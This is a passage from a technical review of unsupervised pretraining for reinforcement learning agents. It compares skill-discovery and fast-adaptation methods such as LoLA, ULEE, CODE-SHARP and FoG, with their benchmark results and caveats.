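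U2O's critic has an advantage over the novelty-trained critics that Rajeswar and colleagues found harmful, because *z* selects value estimates for a reward that resembles the task. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead pretrains only a policy, through imitation, and then briefly warms up a new critic on the stored data.

### The Laplacian Keyboard

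U2O changes the chosen policy's weights. The Laplacian Keyboard, by Chandrasekar and Machado, keeps the pretrained policies fixed and learns to switch between them. Switching allows behaviour that no single weighted sum of features would produce, such as collecting one item and then going elsewhere for another.

The method treats the environment as a graph in which transitions link the states. Its features are eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes these links. The first few features vary gradually across the environment, and later ones rise and fall over shorter distances. A few features can therefore represent a smooth reward well, but not a reward confined to one state.

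Chandrasekar and Machado proved that, with the first *k* features, the error in the best policy's estimated value is at most

‖r‖ / ((1 − γ)√λₖ₊₁).

Here ‖r‖ measures how much the reward changes between neighbouring states, and λₖ₊₁, the eigenvalue of the first omitted feature, never exceeds 2. For a reward of 1 at a single cell of a grid that wraps around at the edges, ‖r‖ is 1 under a random walk. At γ = 0.99, the bound is at least 71 however many features the agent uses, while no value can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only for smooth rewards.

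To solve a task, a controller chooses a weight vector, runs the corresponding policy for five steps, and chooses again. Chandrasekar and Machado pretrained on data collected by APS and trained the controller for 200,000 steps on each task. The table shows averages over four tasks per body and 30 runs. The last two columns show the return collected during those 200,000 steps divided by the return of TD3 trained from scratch.

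| Body | Gain over zero-shot, 10 features | Gain over zero-shot, 50 features | Relative to scratch, 10 features | Relative to scratch, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 15% | 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Quadruped | 3% | 26% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Walker | 447% | 72% | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The largest percentage gains partly reflect low zero-shot scores. With one feature, the controller has only two behaviours, but switching between them more than doubled the score on every half-cheetah and Walker task. With 50 features, however, the controller scored 20% below the zero-shot policy when the half cheetah had to walk backwards. The controller could have chosen the zero-shot weights at every step, but it did not reliably find them. Chandrasekar and Machado suggest starting from those weights in future.

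The pretrained agent learned faster at first than the agent trained from scratch, but did not necessarily reach a higher final score. The agent trained from scratch had no stored data, so the faster learning could come from the pretrained behaviours, the extra experience, or both.

### Adapting within a few episodes

The example with three states suggested that a collection may contain better policies than the one regression selects. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on 64 tasks in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their method, LoLA, freezes the policy network and searches only for a better *z*, so it adjusts a few hundred numbers instead of the network's millions of weights. It starts with the *z* from regression, tries several nearby vectors from the same state, and moves towards those that earn more reward.

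Within 20 episodes, LoLA improved performance by about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on a humanoid. When Sikchi and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole policy with a new critic, performance dropped sharply at first. On the humanoid, the agent lost its pretrained behaviour and did not recover quickly. LoLA avoided this drop, but it has to reset the environment to chosen states, which is easy in a simulator and often impractical with a real robot.

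Sikchi and colleagues also examined why the policies that regression selected were suboptimal. Errors in the fitted reward were one cause, because searching with the true reward gave better results. Further offline training on the fitted reward could also improve performance, which suggests that pretraining had not fully optimised every policy in the collection.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning the whole policy worked better than using frozen skills. They kept the stored data and the pretrained critic and trained for up to 1 million steps, whereas Sikchi and colleagues discarded the data and trained for 300 episodes. Searching among frozen policies may therefore be better for quick gains, while longer training leaves time to improve on the best of them. Keeping the data may also matter, since *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) reports that deleting it can make a pretrained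 agent rapidly lose its abilities during fine-tuning.

The agent can also estimate the weights online when nobody can relabel the stored data. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), the agent keeps track of all weight vectors that are plausible given the rewards so far, and follows the policy that would collect the most reward under the most favourable of them. Suppose that in the original example, with rewards of 2, −1 and 1, the agent has seen only the reward of 2 in state 1. The second weight could still be positive, which would make state 3 the best, so the agent goes there. It receives 1, infers that the second weight is −1, and returns to state 1 without visiting state 2.

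On standard simulated bodies, this method matched or exceeded regression on a much larger labelled dataset after only a handful of episodes. Bagot and colleagues use a similar search but have tested it only in a 9 by 9 grid. Rupf and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, but their method also worked well when this was not exactly true.

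## Pretraining on goals the agent sets itself

LoLA and similar methods adapt quickly by searching among existing policies. If none of those policies suits the task, the agent has to explore, notice what earns a reward and do it again. Pappalardo argues that pretraining should develop this ability directly, because an agent facing a broad range of unknown tasks cannot solve them all zero-shot. On this view, coverage is useful only as far as it helps the agent adapt.

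Meta-learning trains an agent to learn quickly, and it normally requires people to design many practice tasks. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) generated the tasks automatically. They turned each DIAYN skill into a task, with the discriminator's probability for that skill as the reward. Meta-learning on these tasks improved substantially on learning from scratch. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the method by changing the tasks as the agent learns.

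### Practising adaptation

Pappalardo's method, ULEE, gives the agent a series of episodes in one environment with one hidden goal. The policy is a transformer, a network that can use its earlier inputs. At each step it receives its observation, its previous action and the reward that followed, but no description of the goal. Training maximises reward over the whole series, so exploring in an early episode can increase reward in a later one. After pretraining, the agent can adapt to a new task with its weights fixed, using only its recent experience. The theorem about the best starting point assumed an agent that could adjust its state distribution directly, whereas ULEE trains the network that must adapt to new tasks.

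A goal is useful for practice if the agent sometimes reaches it and sometimes fails. Earlier methods usually judged this by the agent's immediate performance. ULEE instead measures difficulty after the agent has had time to adapt, as the failure rate over the last five episodes. Suppose the agent never reaches a goal in its first episode but, after exploring, reaches it in three of the last five. The goal would look impossible from the first episode, but its difficulty after adaptation is 0.4, so ULEE keeps it for practice.

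Measuring difficulty this way takes a whole series of episodes, so ULEE trains a network to predict it. A separate search policy explores each new environment and earns more reward for reaching states that are predicted to be harder. It proposes about 34 of the states it visits as goals, and ULEE picks one at random from those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Every proposed goal is reachable, because the search policy has already reached it.

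By default, the agent in ULEE achieves a goal when the grid has the same number of objects of each kind as the chosen state, even if the two states differ in other ways. Walking across a room doesn't change these counts, so it can't achieve a new goal, but merging two objects into a third can.

### Results in unfamiliar grids

Pappalardo tested ULEE in grids of 13 by 13 cells, divided into four or six rooms. The agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. Objects interact according to rules that differ between environments, and in the harder tasks the agent may have to trigger one or two rules before it can reach the goal. The test tasks use combinations of goals, rules and objects that did not occur in pretraining.

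Within 20 episodes, ULEE's policy reached more than twice as many goals as either random actions or DIAYN's skills. It also had better zero-shot performance, and its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes. The agent still couldn't solve the hardest tasks, and in two of the three sets of environments it earned no reward on 60% of tasks. One reason may be that its memory covers only about 256 steps, the length of a single failed episode.

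Judging goals by performance after adaptation helped more as the environments became harder. When a random policy proposed the goals, the agent improved only over its first few episodes. ULEE kept improving with longer pretraining, up to 5 billion steps, while DIAYN levelled off or got worse.

ULEE differs from DIAYN both in how it chooses goals and in practising adapting to them, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of either difference. The DIAYN agent tried each of ten skills twice and then kept the best. Meta-learning on DIAYN's skills, which Gupta and colleagues had proposed, would have separated the two effects, but Pappalardo did not test it.

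To test longer learning, Pappalardo fine-tuned one policy on 2,048 tasks for 1 billion steps. ULEE performed better throughout than DIAYN and two agents trained from scratch, one of which had an RND novelty bonus. DIAYN's small early advantage over training from scratch soon disappeared. ULEE was also a better starting point for 5 billion steps of meta-learning on tasks with rewards.

These comparisons don't count the 6.25 billion steps ULEE used for pretraining, including the search for goals. In the test with 2,048 tasks, pretraining could save at most 1 billion steps, so it would take at least seven such sets of tasks to save as many steps as pretraining used.

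Choosing what counts as a goal also brings in human knowledge. Pappalardo pretrained other agents on goals that specified the agent's position and the exact contents of the grid. The table shows average returns in environments with new layouts, after 20 episodes of adaptation.

| Task | DIAYN, object counts | DIAYN, exact grid | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
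| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross an empty 16 by 16 room | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Changing the type of goal reduced ULEE's return for unlocking a door from 0.75 to 0.02. Goals based on object counts probably lead the agent to practise changing things, while goals based on exact grids also reward it for going to new places. The results for the empty room are less certain, with standard deviations of up to 0.42 over 4 seeds.

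### Skills written as programs

A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can supply more detailed knowledge about which goals are worthwhile. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) uses one to write skills as short Python programs. Each program tests whether the agent has succeeded and lists the conditions that must be met first, each paired with an earlier skill that can bring it about.

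For example, crafting a stone pickaxe requires wood, stone and a nearby table. If the agent has no stone, the program switches to the skill for mining stone. That skill may in turn require a wooden pickaxe, so the program switches again. At every step, the program repeats these checks, gives the policy a skill to practise, and rewards the policy for completing it. The agent therefore only has to learn the last part of a new skill, starting from a state where its requirements are already met.

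In each round, the foundation model drafts ten skills and selects up to two. A copy of the agent practises them, and CODE-SHARP keeps a skill if its success rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. The foundation model also revises existing skills, for example by moving "craft a stone sword" ahead of "enter the dungeon". Only a policy trained from scratch chooses the agent's actions.

Bornemann and colleagues tested the agent on 22 achievements in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of Craftax. They compared it with ELLM (from *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*) and OMNI, in which a foundation model also proposes tasks. The table gives success rates after 100 million steps with no assigned task.

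| Achievement | CODE-SHARP | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defeat a zombie | 13.5% | 97.3% | 86.3% |
| Sleep and wake up | 0% | 85.0% | 0.3% |
| Median of all 22 | 94.8% | 8.1% | 15.8% |
| Mean of all 22 | 67.2% | 39.8% | 39.2% |

The median makes CODE-SHARP's advantage look larger than it is, because CODE-SHARP did very well on just over half of the achievements and poorly on several others. It was far better at long crafting sequences but neglected some simpler abilities.

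### The diamond test

To test whether these skills speed up later learning, Bornemann and colleagues trained the same agents for another 200 million steps on only the diamond-mining skills and their prerequisites. The success rate rose to 63.2% (± 2.14 points over five runs). They compared this with the method in *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gives a language model the goal and has it plan the skills needed to reach it.

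| Agent | Total steps | Diamond success |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP, before directed training | 100 million | 16.0% |
| CODE-SHARP, after directed training | 300 million | 63.2% |
| SCALAR with a transformer | 1 billion | 45.0% |
| SCALAR with a simpler network | 1 billion | 88.2% |
| Best agent without a language model | 1 billion | 46.9% |

Bornemann and colleagues chose SCALAR's transformer version for comparison because their own agent also uses a transformer. They caution that the two methods trained under different conditions, since one first explored without a goal and the other trained for the task throughout. SCALAR's main version, which uses a simpler network, scored much higher than either transformer agent, but it trained for more than three times as many steps as CODE-SHARP.

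If the comparison with the 45% result is fair, pretraining saved at least as many steps on the first task as it used. But the 100 million steps may not include all the training. In every round, a copy of the agent trains on the candidate skills for as many epochs as the agent does. If the count excludes the copy's training, pretraining used considerably more experience than the table shows.

The test also lacks an agent trained from scratch on the finished programs. CODE-SHARP passes on both the policy's weights and a set of rewards that break the task into short steps, so a new agent might learn to mine diamonds quickly from the rewards alone.

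In a larger test on an extended version of the game, CODE-SHARP trained one agent for 2 billion steps and discovered about 90 skills. A foundation model then wrote a plan for each of four long tasks, and the agent carried out the plans without further training. It averaged 50.5, compared with 47.9 for an agent pretrained on the game's own rewards and fine-tuned for each task, and 12.2 for agents trained only on the individual tasks. Broad practice therefore helped a lot, although only CODE-SHARP's agent had a planner that knew the tasks.

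Zabounidis and colleagues also found that training only for a goal has disadvantages. Their main agent entered the dungeon in 58% of attempts, compared with 77–97% for agents rewarded for every achievement. It skipped fighting because entering the dungeon did not strictly require it, but the other agents learned to fight along the way and so survived longer.

### How much the foundation model already knows

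Bornemann and colleagues removed all mention of the 22 achievements from the information they gave the foundation model, but in the main experiments the model still received the game's source code, which contains the crafting rules. Their instructions also suggested categories of skills and explained how to test whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe.

Without the source code, the average success rate fell from 73.3% to 62.3%, both measured with a smaller foundation model than in the main test. The median hardly changed, but the agent never learned to make iron tools or mine diamonds. The foundation model had instead used recipes from Minecraft, a similar game with different rules. The diamond result therefore depends on knowledge of the rules, which most of the earlier pretraining methods do not have.

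In a simulated kitchen, CODE-SHARP achieved a median success rate of 66.7% on 98 household tasks, compared with 0% for ELLM and OMNI, even though its foundation model received only a description of the initial state and no source code. However, the model's familiarity with kitchens may have helped, and the success rate on tasks with four or more steps was only 6.9%.

The language model can correct some of its mistakes using the agent's experience. Zabounidis and colleagues changed the game so that an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one. SCALAR's success at collecting diamonds fell from 88.1% to 5.4%, but recovered to 86.1% after the language model examined successful attempts and corrected the recipe. This only works if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance. A language model may also fail to suggest a skill at all. In Crafter, ELLM's language model never suggested making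 a wooden pickaxe.

CODE-SHARP's pretraining is unsupervised in that no person specifies a task or provides its reward. DIAYN is unsupervised in a stronger sense, because its agent also has no information about which outcomes people value. Some of CODE-SHARP's rewards, such as the one for obtaining an iron pickaxe, are almost the same as achievements in the later task. Its results therefore combine the benefit of practising before the task with the benefit of guessing the task correctly. Testing it on goals that a foundation model would be unlikely to suggest would help separate the two.

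### Skills nobody wants

An agent rewarded only for diversity has no reason to prefer safe or useful behaviour. METRA's simulated cheetah, for instance, learned to travel by rolling, which could damage a real robot. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* proposes FoG, which multiplies METRA's reward by a score *f* for the state the agent enters:

r = f(s′) (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The score is 1 for a desirable state and α, usually 0, for an undesirable one. When the agent observes its exact state, a language model such as ChatGPT writes the scoring function. For the cheetah, the function checks whether the body has tilted more than 90 degrees. When the agent observes images, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, checks whether the image is closer to "flips over" or "stands normally".

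With image observations, the cheetah trained with METRA flipped in over 70% of episodes. The one trained with FoG rarely flipped and covered a similar range of positions. With a method that learned from example videos, the cheetah still flipped in more than 35% of episodes, because the method's classifier had relied on the colour of the floor. FoG also made agents favour safe areas, although a hand-written score worked better for this. All these results come from 3 runs per method.

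A score of 0 removes the reward for undesirable behaviour without penalising it. METRA normally subtracts reward when the agent moves against the direction *z*, but with α = 0 the agent can do this in an undesirable posture without losing reward. It could walk forwards, roll back, and then earn the same reward again. The cheetah's low flip rate suggests that it did not exploit this, but a negative score for rolling would guard against it more directly.

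Steering can also remove useful diversity. When the four-legged robot had to avoid flipping, it flipped in fewer than 20% of episodes with α = 0 but hardly left its starting point. Raising α to 0.1 eliminated the flips and restored much of the exploration. A small reward for undesirable states probably let the robot keep learning to move before it could do so safely. When the cheetah had to avoid flipping and also stay out of one area, it learned only to avoid flipping.

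A controller choosing among FoG's cheetah skills learned to reach goals faster than one using METRA's. In a robot kitchen, the arm moved to different areas when given different instructions, but the researchers found no way to use these skills to improve performance on later tasks. FoG also scores one state at a time, so it can miss undesirable behaviour that shows up only across a sequence of states.

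People can judge whole sequences instead. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, show a person two short pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. A network learns a reward from these choices, and the agent adds it to LSD's reward for distance. Giving the learned reward more weight makes the skills safer but less varied. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also involves people during training, but uses labels for what a behaviour means.

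Hussonnois and colleagues measured the effect on a later task in a room with four hazardous areas. A controller learned to reach random goals using frozen skills, without information about the hazards.

| Skills from | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, without human preferences | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| LSD with human preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |
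| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Simulated human preferences, generated by a program that applied a fixed rule, nearly halved the safety cost while barely reducing success. Optimising for these preferences first was safer still, but left too little variety among the skills to reach many of the goals. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as unsafe as LSD's. In a separate test, the researchers themselves provided 1,400 comparisons in an hour, and the skills were nearly as good as with the fixed rule. Every goal lay outside the hazardous areas, so the small loss in success does not show how well the agent would learn a task that required entering one.
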